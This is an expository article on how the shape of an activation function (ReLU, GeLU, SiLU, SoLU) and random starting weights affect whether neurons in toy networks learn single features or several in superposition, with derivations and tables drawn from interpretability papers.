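# How the shape of an activation function affects whether neurons learn single features

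## Neurons, features and activation functions

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units, called neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each neuron takes in numbers from the previous layer and outputs a single number. Training gradually adjusts the constants inside the neurons to lower the loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Nobody chooses in advance what each neuron will detect, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reconstruct what a trained network computes, have to find out afterwards. Some neurons respond to one recognisable property of the input, which makes this work much easier, but many others respond to several unrelated properties. Which kind of neuron training produces depends partly on the activation function, the curve that turns a neuron's summed input into its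 output, and on where along that curve each neuron starts.

### What a neuron computes

A neuron works in two steps. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and adds one more constant, the bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The activation function f then turns the pre-activation z into the neuron's output, f(z). Without it, a network with many layers could compute only what a single layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

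The bias shifts a neuron along the activation function's curve without changing the curve's shape. For example, the activation function ReLU returns z when z is positive and zero otherwise. If a ReLU neuron has a bias of −0.3, a weighted input of 0.2 produces zero and a weighted input of 1 produces 0.7. With a bias of +0.3, the same inputs produce 0.5 and 1.3, and even a weighted input of zero produces 0.3. A negative bias on a ReLU neuron therefore acts as a threshold, but it also subtracts a fixed amount from every response that passes the threshold.

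### Features, and neurons with one or several of them

A feature is a property of the input that is useful for the network to represent, such as a picture containing a curve or a text being in French. The field has no settled definition. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for a property that most humans would recognise. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) tentatively favours a property for which a sufficiently large network would have a dedicated neuron. These definitions can pick out different properties, because a network may make good use of a property that people have no word for.

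Toy experiments avoid the problem by using made-up features, so the experimenter knows what they are and can check every neuron against them. Each input begins as a long list of numbers, one entry per feature. An entry is zero most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The probability that an entry is not zero is called the feature density, written ε, and features with a low density are called sparse.

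A monosemantic neuron responds to only one feature. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Each of these neurons responds to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels in one particular orientation. As the picture rotates, the neuron gradually stops firing and its neighbour in the family starts. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. One in the same network, 4e:55, fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to excite it contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate motifs, which suggests that the neuron isn't detecting something subtle that cats and cars have in common. Polysemantic neurons make a network's wiring hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, a single weight carries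 25 possible connections that can't be considered individually.

Monosemanticity is hard to prove outside toy experiments. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a language-model neuron for French text that also fires on French names in non-French text. Whether it represents one feature or two depends on what counts as "French". A researcher would also have to rule out every rare feature the neuron might respond to, including those that a random sample of text would miss.

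### Superposition and interference

Some polysemanticity occurs because there are more features than neurons. If a layer has 1,000 neurons and the data contain 10,000 useful features, the features cannot each have their own neuron.

The outputs of a layer with n neurons are n numbers, which define a point in n-dimensional space. A network can represent a feature as a direction in that space, and the stronger the feature, the further the point lies along that direction. Only n directions can all be at right angles to one another, but the space has room for many more that are nearly so. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles.

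Superposition causes interference, the part of a neuron's input that comes from features other than the one it represents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which three features share two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart. Three neurons in the next layer each measure how far the point lies along one of these directions. When only the first feature is present, at strength t, the first neuron's pre-activation is t. The other two get −t/2, which is interference. ReLU turns both of those into zero, so the readout is exact. When two features are present at strength t, each of their neurons gets t − t/2, half of what it should. When all three are present at strength t, they cancel, and the result is indistinguishable from an empty input. Superposition is therefore reasonable for sparse features, which seldom occur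 together, but poor for dense ones.

ReLU alone does not remove positive interference. Five features spread evenly around a plane have neighbours 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength adds about 0.31 to each neighbour's pre-activation. A bias of −0.31 cancels that, but it also cuts the neuron's response to its own feature from 1 to 0.69, which larger weights can compensate for. Elhage and colleagues describe trained toy models that combine a slightly negative bias with larger weights.

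A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition, even when it has enough neurons to give each feature its own. If a layer of two neurons represents two features, one on each neuron, and the whole arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features. The two feature directions are still at right angles, so they don't interfere with each other, and, as Shi and colleagues point out, reversing the rotation recovers the original arrangement.

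### Why the neuron axes are special

For some representations, there is no reason to expect features to line up with single neurons. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to encode words, pass straight into another layer of weighted sums. Rotating all the embeddings and building the opposite rotation into the next layer's weights therefore changes the meaning of every coordinate but leaves the network's outputs the same.

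When an activation function acts on each neuron separately, rotating the pre-activations before it and rotating back afterwards can change the result. For example, ReLU turns the pre-activations (1, −1) of two neurons into (1, 0). If we first rotate them by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Interpretability researchers call the neuron axes a privileged basis because the function operates along them and no others. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, identified every invertible linear map that can be applied before the activation function and undone afterwards with another linear map. For ReLU, these maps can only reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number, so they don't mix neurons.

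The neuron axes are special because of the form of the activation function, not because of anything inherent in coordinates. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) uses activation functions built to single out other directions, which rarely coincide with the neuron axes. Some parts of a network have no privileged basis of this kind. In a transformer, the architecture of today's language models, an activation function acts on each neuron in the MLP layers, but none acts on the residual stream, the running sum that carries results between layers.

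A privileged axis need not be monosemantic (represent a single feature), as *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) notes. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) says that the activation function creates an incentive for features to align with neurons, but that the gain from packing in extra features can overwhelm it. The strength of this incentive should then depend on the activation function.

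### Four activation functions

*Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) writes three of the activation functions that matter here as the input multiplied by a gate, a factor between 0 and 1 that never falls as the input rises.

- ReLU (rectified linear unit) is max(0, x). Its gate is a switch, 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones.
- GeLU (Gaussian error linear unit) is x·Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, introduced it as a smoothed ReLU.
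- SiLU (sigmoid linear unit) is x·σ(x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid, another S-shaped curve from 0 to 1.

| x | ReLU | GeLU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.142 |
| −2 | 0 | −0.046 | −0.238 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.269 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.996 | 2.858 |

ReLU, GeLU and SiLU nearly agree for large positive and large negative inputs, but they differ closer to zero. ReLU is zero for every negative input, while GeLU and SiLU dip below zero and then rise back toward it as the input becomes more negative.

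The bottom of GeLU's dip is where its slope is zero. By the product rule the slope is Φ(x) + x·φ(x), where φ is the bell curve of the normal distribution, the slope of Φ. Setting this to zero gives

Φ(x) = −x·φ(x)

The equation has no closed-form solution, but a numerical search gives x ≈ −0.752. At that point Φ is about 0.226 and φ is about 0.301, which satisfies the equation because 0.752 × 0.301 ≈ 0.226. The value of the function there is −0.752 × 0.226, or about −0.170. The slope changes at the rate φ(x)·(2 − x²), which is negative to the left of −√2 and positive between −√2 and √2. As x increases from far below zero, the slope falls from zero to about −0.129 at x = −√2 ≈ −1.414, then rises through zero to one half at x = 0, and stays positive from there on. The slope crosses zero only once, so the function has only one minimum.

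SiLU's slope is σ(x)·(1 + x·(1 − σ(x))). Since σ(x) is never zero, the slope is zero only when x·(1 − σ(x)) = −1, which gives a minimum at x ≈ −1.278. Rearranging this equation gives x·σ(x) = x + 1, so SiLU's minimum value is about −0.278. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017), in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, regard this minimum as a "soft floor" that discourages large weights. GeLU is approximately x·σ(1.702x), which is SiLU shrunk by a factor of 1.702 both horizontally and vertically. Shrinking SiLU's minimum by this factor puts it at x ≈ −0.751 with a value of about −0.164, very near the true figures for GeLU.

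SoLU, the softmax linear unit, is a different sort of object, because each neuron's output depends on the whole layer. Elhage and colleagues obtained it by replacing the sigmoid in the approximate GeLU with the softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + … + e^(xₙ))

*Softmax Linear Units* introduced an activation function, SoLU, to favour features that sit on single neurons, with partial success in language models. SoLU multiplies each entry of a layer's input by that entry's softmax value, so large entries suppress small ones. For example, (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). An input concentrated on one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), comes through almost unchanged, whereas one spread evenly over four, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size.

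### Functions with and without a scale

ReLU has no natural scale, because ReLU(λx) = λ·ReLU(x) for any positive λ. Multiplying a neuron's weights and bias by ten multiplies its output by ten, and dividing its outgoing weights by ten then restores the network's original function. A bias of −1 on a ReLU neuron therefore means little by itself, since its effect depends on its size relative to the weighted inputs.

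Unlike ReLU, GeLU changes shape when its input is rescaled, because GeLU(λx) = λ·x·Φ(λx) and Φ also depends on λ. A neuron with large weights has a gate that switches abruptly, much like ReLU's; Hendrycks and Gimpel note that GeLU becomes ReLU as the width of the Gaussian shrinks to zero. A neuron with very small weights and no bias stays where Φ is close to one half, so it roughly halves its input. That is nearly a linear operation, and a linear operation gives the neuron axes no special status. Godfrey and colleagues proved that the only linear maps that can pass through GeLU are reorderings of the neurons. For normally distributed inputs and large λ, they put the typical gap between GeLU(λx) and λ·GeLU(x) at about 0.127λ. GeLU's minimum is at a fixed pre-activation of −0.752, which matters when experimenters choose a GeLU network's initial biases.

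### Equal loss, different neurons

Training lowers the loss, which depends only on the network's outputs and not directly on how many features each neuron represents. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained small networks that reached the same loss, though some had mostly monosemantic neurons and others had mostly polysemantic ones. Something other than the final loss must therefore determine which kind of network training finds.

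One can picture the loss as a landscape over all possible settings of the weights and biases, where training moves downhill from a random starting point. A basin is a region from which training settles into the same kind of solution. The basin a run ends in can depend on the starting point, the step size and the shape of the landscape. The activation function affects that shape. It also affects each step, because its slope at a neuron's current pre-activation multiplies every correction to that neuron's weights and bias. When a ReLU neuron has a negative pre-activation, the slope is zero, so its weights and bias receive no correction from that input. A GeLU neuron almost always receives some correction, but the sign of the slope flips at −0.752. To raise the neuron's output, training pushes the pre-activation up if it is above that point and further down if it is below.

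## Theory: when the loss favours one feature per neuron

Theorists can work out which solution has the lowest loss without analysing how training reaches it, and in very small networks they can sometimes do so exactly. Which solution has the lowest loss depends largely on how often features occur together and on how the activation function treats small inputs.

### A linear model keeps only the top features

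In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues train a model to compress a list of features into a smaller number of hidden values and then recover the list. A weight matrix W gives each feature i a direction Wᵢ in the hidden space. To recover feature i, the model takes the dot product of the hidden values with Wᵢ and adds a bias. The loss is the sum of the features' squared errors, each multiplied by the feature's importance Iᵢ.

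Without an activation function, the loss has roughly this form:

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The first sum is zero when every feature has a direction of length 1. The second measures interference and is zero when all the directions are at right angles. Suppose there are two equally important features but only one dimension to store them in. Keeping one and dropping the other gives a total of 1. Storing both at full length, in opposite directions, makes the first sum zero but the second sum 2. Shortening the directions can bring the total back down to 1 but never below it, so storing both is no better than storing one. If one feature is more important, the best choice is to keep it and drop the other.

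Elhage and colleagues trained a linear model with five hidden dimensions on 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. The model stored the five most important features and ignored the rest, however sparse the features were. Sparsity makes no difference because a stored feature improves the output and interferes with other features only when it is present, so making features rarer reduces the benefit and the interference by the same factor.

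### ReLU removes part of the cost

A ReLU on the output removes that link. Shi and colleagues consider two features stored in one dimension, each equal to 1 with probability ε and otherwise zero. The hidden value is h = x₁ − x₂, and the model reconstructs the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). When only one feature is present, both reconstructions are correct. They fail only when both features are present and cancel, which happens with probability ε². The expected squared error is therefore 2ε², compared with ε for storing one feature and dropping the other. Sharing the dimension gives a lower error whenever ε is below one half, and at ε = 0.1 the error is one fifth as large. A linear readout of the same hidden value cannot explain more than half of either feature's variance, however sparse the features are.

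When only feature i is present, at full strength, feature i contributes an error of (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² in the model of Elhage and colleagues, and every absent feature j contributes ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)², each multiplied by that feature's importance. A negative overlap Wᵢ·Wⱼ therefore adds nothing to the loss, and neither does a positive one that a negative bias cancels. With very sparse features, almost every non-empty input contains a single feature, so these terms make up most of the loss.

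The trained models followed this pattern. On dense features, the ReLU model stored the same five most important features as the linear model. As Elhage and colleagues made the features sparser, the ReLU model began to store less important ones in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Eventually all the features overlapped and the biases turned negative.

### What a threshold lets through

The size of the interference is easy to estimate when the directions are random. Take 512 features with random directions of length 1 in 64 dimensions. The overlap between two such directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√64 = 0.125. If s features are present, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mean squared strength is 1/3, and the interference at an absent feature's reading has a standard deviation of

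√(s / (3 × 64))

This is 0.20 with eight features present and 0.10 with two. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) gives the same scaling, √(s/d) for d dimensions, without the factor for varying strengths.

The table shows what happens on an average input when we add a bias of −0.4 to every reading and then apply a ReLU. Its last three rows give the total squared error over all 512 features.

| | 8 features present | 2 features present |
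|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of interference | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Absent features that pass the threshold | about 13 of 504 | about 0.3 of 510 |
| Present features that pass the threshold | about 5 of 8 | about 1.2 of 2 |
| Error with no threshold or ReLU | 21 | 5.3 |
| Error with the threshold at 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| Error if 64 features get a dimension each and the rest are dropped | 2.3 | 0.58 |

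With eight features present, false responses outnumber true ones, but a typical false response exceeds the threshold by less than 0.1, while a feature at full strength exceeds it by 0.6. The threshold therefore removes most of the error, even though it doesn't cleanly separate present features from absent ones. Reading all 512 features linearly is far worse than giving 64 of them a dimension each, but reading them with a threshold is about twice as good as giving 64 a dimension each.

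Sparser inputs also allow a lower threshold. When two features are present instead of eight, the interference has half the standard deviation, so the threshold can drop from 0.4 to 0.2 and stay the same number of standard deviations above the interference. The lower threshold subtracts half as much from each true response.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) prove in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* that, when features are either absent or present at full strength, a bias near −1/2 makes it possible to identify exactly which ones are present. The feature directions must be spread out evenly with small overlaps, and the number of features present must be well below d/log n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the total number of features. The result holds with high probability for randomly chosen features. For it to hold for every possible combination of features,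 only about √d could be present at once. The theorem describes how capacity grows in large layers, but its constants are too strict to guarantee anything for 512 features in 64 dimensions.

A threshold cannot remove the interference that reaches a feature when that feature is present, because a neuron that lets the signal through also lets the interference through. This limits how low the loss can go. *The Persian Rug* (2024) derives a lower bound for sparse features of about ε²/r per feature, ignoring logarithmic factors, where r is the number of hidden dimensions per feature. The bound holds for any activation function that acts on each reading separately. The function's shape can therefore change how close a model gets to the bound, but not how the bound scales with sparsity.

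### Sharper filters make sharing pay more

A ReLU with a negative bias outputs zero for small inputs, whereas a power function such as t³ shrinks them smoothly. An input of 1 stays at 1, while an overlap of 0.125 becomes 0.002. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, analysed the model of Elhage and colleagues with no bias and an output activation of tᵐ, where m is odd. They asked how much lower the loss can be with the best possible weights than with a model that always outputs zero.

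If the activation is linear, or if no directions overlap, the reduction is of order εd. With exponent m and overlapping directions, it can reach order εdᵐ, provided there are more than dᵐ features and their density is no higher than about d⁻ᵐ. The exponent matters because it shrinks the errors caused by overlaps. One can choose dᵐ directions whose overlaps are all of order 1/√d. Raising such an overlap to the power m and squaring the result gives an error of about d⁻ᵐ, so dᵐ of these errors add up to only about 1. In 64 dimensions with m = 3, this would make room for about 262,000 features instead of 64, up to a constant factor.

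The conditions are extreme, since at that density an input drawn from 262,000 features contains at most one of them on average. For denser features, the upper and lower bounds no longer match, and numerical optimisation with 10 and 15 dimensions and 6,000 features didn't show which is closer to the true value. If the feature strengths follow a suitably bell-shaped distribution, the reduction can't exceed order d at any density, so raising the exponent eventually stops helping.

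In these models, an activation function that filters out interference works against monosemanticity, because it encourages features to share dimensions. Better filtering reduces the loss that sharing causes, so the best solution can represent more features.

### When a feature gets a whole dimension

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, ask how the best solution divides its dimensions among features of different importance. They define the capacity of feature i as

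Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where the sum includes feature i itself. Capacity is the fraction of a dimension that a feature gets. It is 1 for a direction at right angles to all the others, 1/2 for each member of an opposite pair and 2/3 for each of three directions 120 degrees apart. A dropped feature has capacity 0. In the example with 512 random directions, each feature has a capacity of about 0.11. The capacities can never add up to more than the number of dimensions, and here they add up to about 57 out of 64.

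In the best solution, moving a little capacity from one feature to another can't lower the loss. A little more capacity must therefore reduce the loss equally for every feature that has only part of a dimension. A feature gets a whole dimension if more capacity would still reduce the loss by more than this amount once it has one, and it gets nothing if even its first bit of capacity would reduce the loss by less. Partial shares are optimal only if returns diminish, so that the first bit of capacity reduces the loss more than the last. If returns increase, the best solution gives each feature either a whole dimension or nothing.

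To find out which case applies, Scherlis and colleagues study a network whose neurons square their weighted inputs. The network adds up the squares and a bias to approximate the target Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i, and it has fewer neurons than features. A neuron that takes in two features also produces a term in xᵢxⱼ, which the target doesn't contain. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

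(k − 1) Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here k is the kurtosis, the average of xᵢ⁴, which is large when most of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. For a normally distributed feature, k is 3. For a feature that is usually zero and otherwise drawn uniformly from a range centred on zero, k is 9/(5ε), or 18 at a density of 0.1. Sparsity raises k, which gives the first sum, the benefit of representing features, more weight relative to interference.

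At k = 3 both sums have the same weight, as in the linear model with equal importances, and sharing dimensions between features does not reduce the loss. At or below this value, the most important features get one dimension each and the rest get none. Above it, returns to capacity diminish, so features with importance above some level λ get a whole dimension, those below 2λ/(k − 1) get nothing, and those in between get part of one. λ is the value that makes the capacities add up to the number of neurons.

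In an example with six features and three neurons, five of the features are equally important. At a density of 0.1, the formulas give the sixth feature a whole dimension if it is more than about 2.1 times as important as the others, and nothing if it is less than about 0.18 times as important. At a density of 0.6, where k is exactly 3, the intermediate range vanishes, so the sixth feature goes from nothing to a whole dimension as its importance passes that of the others.

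Scherlis and colleagues then replaced the square with ReLU and GeLU, and trained both their own model and that of Elhage and colleagues. The results were broadly the same for every combination: each feature got a whole dimension or none at mild sparsity, and features got partial shares at greater sparsity. The boundaries between these patterns moved with the activation function and the model. With six features in three dimensions, even a feature orders of magnitude more important than the rest shared dimensions in the model of Elhage and colleagues, which never happened in the squaring model. The choice of task therefore seems to matter at least as much here as the choice between ReLU and GeLU.

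### From dimensions to neurons

A feature can have a whole dimension to itself without aligning with a single neuron, because rotating all the feature directions together doesn't change any feature's capacity. The rotation doesn't change the compression model's outputs either, since that model applies its ReLU to the recovered features and not to the hidden values.

To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer as well. They used ten features and five neurons, with each feature 0.75 times as important as the one before. For each density they reported, they trained 1,000 networks and kept the one with the lowest loss.

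| Feature density | Neurons with one feature | What the other neurons do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | – |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 2 neurons share 3 features |
| 0.15 | 2 | 3 neurons share 5 features |
| 0.12 | 1 | 4 neurons share 6 features |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 5 neurons share 8 features |
| 0.04 or less | 0 | each feature uses a pair of neurons |

Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so the sparsest solution has room for all ten features. In this model, the loss favours one feature per neuron when features are dense, and at intermediate densities it does so only for the most important features.

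A weakness of the model is that it only has to reproduce its input, and a ReLU in the hidden layer does not help with that. When Elhage and colleagues gave the hidden neurons a bias, training made it positive. This moved the neurons onto the straight part of ReLU, where they behave linearly and there is no incentive to line features up with neurons. To avoid this, the researchers changed the task to computing the absolute value of each feature, which needs the bend in ReLU because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With three features and six neurons, the network used two neurons for each feature, one for positive and one for negative values.

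If there are enough neurons for every feature, a penalty on activity can also favour single features. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) considers networks whose neurons can't have negative outputs and whose loss penalises the square of each output. Suppose two independent features are each spread evenly between 0 and 1. On separate neurons, their average squared outputs add up to 0.67. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees puts their sum on one neuron and their difference on the other. The difference can be negative, so that neuron needs a positive bias to keep its output from falling below zero, and the total rises to 1.17. The paper proves that separate neurons are best whenever each feature can still reach its lowest value while any other is at its highest or lowest. Independent sparse features meet this condition. The argument depends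 on the activity penalty, which an ordinary training loss may not include.

### Solutions with the same loss

A theory that only identifies the lowest-loss solution can't explain why a network learns one solution rather than another with the same loss. In the squaring model with equally important features and a kurtosis of exactly 3, Scherlis and colleagues find that every allocation that uses all the capacity is optimal, so any one feature could have a whole dimension, part of one or none. The rotated versions of the compression model also have equal loss, as did the mostly monosemantic and mostly polysemantic networks that Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger trained.

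Training may not find the best solution, even when that solution is unique. When Elhage and colleagues fitted five features into two dimensions, training often got stuck in an arrangement with a higher loss, and they had to repeat each run several times to get clean results. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner doubt that training would find the highly structured directions used in their proof.

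## Theory: how random starting weights create mixed neurons

When several solutions have the same loss, a network's random starting weights can decide which one training finds. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues use this in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* to explain why polysemantic neurons appear even in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own. At the start of training, one neuron may by chance respond most strongly to two unrelated features, and training can then strengthen both responses instead of separating them. They call this incidental polysemanticity.

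### A network with room for every feature

The forum post *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report by the same group, explains the mechanism using a small network that learns to copy its input. The network has n features and m hidden neurons, with m ≥ n. Each input contains exactly one feature, at strength 1. Wᵢ is the list of weights from feature i to the hidden neurons, and the network reuses these weights to read the feature back out. It has no biases. The hidden neurons have no activation function, so their outputs can be negative, and a ReLU acts only on the final output. When feature i is present, the hidden values are therefore Wᵢ, and the output for feature j is ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ).

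The loss adds an L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the hidden neurons' outputs:

Σᵢ [ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² + λ‖Wᵢ‖₁ ]

The first two terms measure length and interference, as in the linear model, except that the ReLU leaves only positive overlaps. The third is the penalty, which favours putting each feature on a single neuron. The absolute values in a list of length 1 add up to 1 if all its weight is on one neuron, but to 64 if the weight is spread evenly over 4,096 neurons.

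Two arrangements do equally well on this loss. Each feature can have its own neuron, or two features can share a neuron, one with a weight of about 1 and the other with a weight of about −1. Any mixture of the two arrangements does just as well.

### From a small lead to a single neuron

The starting weights are random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 1/√m, which gives each Wᵢ a length near 1. With 4,096 neurons, a typical weight is about 0.016. A feature's largest weight averages about 0.060 and its second largest about 0.056, so the strongest neuron starts only slightly ahead of the next.

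If we ignore interference and a constant factor, training changes each of the feature's weights w at the rate

(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)·w − λ·sign(w)

The first part comes from the reconstruction error and increases every weight in proportion to its size. The second comes from the penalty and pulls every weight towards zero with the same strength. Weights larger than λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) therefore grow, and smaller ones shrink. Suppose this threshold is 0.10 and a feature has weights of 0.12, 0.11 and 0.09 on three neurons. The first weight is twice as far above the threshold as the second, so it grows twice as fast, and the third shrinks.

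The threshold also rises. Early in training, the length of Wᵢ settles just below 1, where the two parts nearly balance. The threshold is then about 1.25 times the standard deviation of the weights, so roughly a fifth of the weights grow and the rest shrink. As the small weights disappear, the length moves closer to 1 and the threshold rises past more of the remaining weights. *Incidental polysemanticity* derives that the number of non-zero weights falls roughly as 1/(λt)², where t is training time, and reaches one when t is about 1/λ. The weights keep their order throughout this winner-take-all process, so the neuron that started slightly ahead ends up representing the feature alone.

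Lecomte and colleagues report that neural noise, like the penalty, can lead to incidental polysemanticity. The distribution of the noise matters, because independent Gaussian noise of equal size on every neuron has the same distribution after any rotation and so can't single out the neuron axes in a linear hidden layer.

### Two features on one neuron

Interference is weak at first, because random lists of weights overlap only slightly. It becomes important when two features have each lost most of their weights but both still have a large weight on the same neuron. The outcome then depends on the signs of those two weights.

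If both weights are positive, or both negative, each feature produces a false response in the other's output. Training pushes both weights towards zero, and it pushes the smaller one harder. For weights of 0.8 and 0.6, the pushes are in the ratio 0.29 to 0.38. The neuron stops representing at least one of the two features. *Incidental polysemanticity* calls this a malign collision, although the collision tends to leave the neuron with fewer features.

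If the signs are opposite, the collision is harmless and the neuron keeps both features. With weights of 1 and −1, each feature produces −1 in the other's output, and the ReLU turns that into zero, as in the earlier example of two features stored in one dimension. The loss is already as low as it can be, so training doesn't separate the two features.

The output ReLU is essential here. With a linear output, the −1 would count as an error, so training would push one of the features to a free neuron. The ReLU makes about half of all collisions harmless to the loss, and the polysemantic neurons that remain after training come from these collisions. A third feature can't join such a neuron without a malign collision, because two of the three would have the same sign.

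### Counting the shared neurons

The probability that two given features have the same strongest neuron at the start is 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of colliding pairs is

n(n − 1)/(2m)

This is the birthday problem, in which a group of 23 people probably contains two who share a birthday even though there are 365 possible days. Half of the collisions have opposite signs, so there are about n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons.

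This calculation ignores features that lose a malign collision and end up somewhere else, but the answer is about the same if we include them. Each neuron has room for one feature with a positive weight and one with a negative weight, so the network has 2m places, and n of them end up occupied. If the occupied places are effectively random, the expected number of neurons with both places filled is

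m · (n/2m) · (n − 1)/(2m − 1) ≈ n²/(4m)

For 256 features, the formula gives these numbers:

| Hidden neurons | Pairs with the same strongest neuron at the start | Neurons with two features | Neurons with one feature | Unused neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 128 | 64 | 128 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 32 | 16 | 224 | 784 |
| 4,096 | 8 | 4 | 248 | 3,844 |
| 65,536 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 255.5 | 65,280 |

The theory predicts that with one neuron per feature, a quarter of the neurons hold two features each and another quarter do nothing. Experiments tested this on networks with n = 256 features and m hidden neurons, with m ranging from 256 to 4,096. The number of polysemantic neurons fell in proportion to n²/m, and the predicted factor of 1/4 was fairly accurate. Every weight ended up at zero or close to 1 or −1, so the features had settled on individual neurons.

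The theory behind the match is incomplete. The group could analyse how the weights concentrate without interference, but had no firm result for all three parts of the loss acting together. In particular, they could not calculate how likely a feature's largest starting weight is to stay the largest through a series of malign collisions.

### Features that occur together

A commenter on *Incidental polysemanticity* objected that the result probably depends on the training data, in which no two features occur together. If each feature appeared independently with a reasonably high probability, the commenter expected polysemanticity to fall sharply, perhaps to zero after enough training. The researchers agreed that the assumption matters but thought it was fairly realistic, since most pairs of unrelated features seldom occur together. They expected the winner-take-all dynamic to dominate most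 of the time, but agreed that this was worth testing.

A short calculation suggests when each side is likely to be right. Suppose two features share a neuron with weights of 1 and −1, and each is present at full strength with probability ε. When both are present, they cancel, and the squared error is 2. Giving one feature a small weight δ on an unused neuron, while keeping its weight vector at length 1, lowers the expected error by about 2ε²δ² but raises the expected penalty by about λεδ. The penalty has the stronger effect when δ is small, so training pushes the new weight back to zero unless it already exceeds about λ/(4ε).

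With λ = 0.001 and a density of 0.1, that limit is 0.0025, so a slight disturbance during training could push the weight past it. With a density of 0.001, the limit is 0.25, and the shared neuron is much more stable. Incidental polysemanticity should therefore be fragile for common features and persistent for rare ones. The calculation covers only pairs of features that have already settled on a neuron, and common features might also separate earlier, before their other weights have disappeared.

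Co-occurrence can also promote polysemanticity. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) analyses sparse autoencoders, wide one-layer networks trained to reconstruct another network's activations from a few active units. It finds that polysemantic units result from features that are often present together, even if the features aren't positively correlated. In the toy network, features that share a neuron have opposite signs, so they cancel when they occur together. A unit in a sparse autoencoder can instead respond to two features with the same sign, and when both are present, one active unit can replace two.

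The commenter also doubted that the L1 penalty was necessary, because a benign collision does not increase the loss with or without it. Without the penalty, the commenter expected every neuron to be highly polysemantic. The researchers agreed that every neuron would then have a non-zero weight for every feature, but replied that this would mean little. The hidden layer has no activation function, so without the penalty one could rotate it freely and no neuron would be special. The commenter accepted this. The penalty is therefore needed to make the question about single neurons meaningful, although in most networks the activation function makes it meaningful. The post notes that L1 penalties on activity are uncommon in practice and suggests looking for winner-take-all dynamics that come from activation functions instead.

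### More neurons, different starts and split neurons

In this account, adding neurons reduces sharing only slowly. With n features, the network needs about n²/4 neurons before the expected number of shared neurons falls below one, or 25 million neurons for 10,000 features. But most neurons can be monosemantic in a much smaller network. With m neurons, the fraction of features that share a neuron is about n/(2m), which is a half when there are as many neurons as features and 5% when there are ten times as many.

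*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) also uses the square of the number of features, in a proof about sparse autoencoders. The proof assumes at least n² neurons for n features, so that under random starting weights each feature has a separate neuron already focused on it. Training then strengthens that focus. The proof needs this many neurons, but smaller networks may succeed with fewer.

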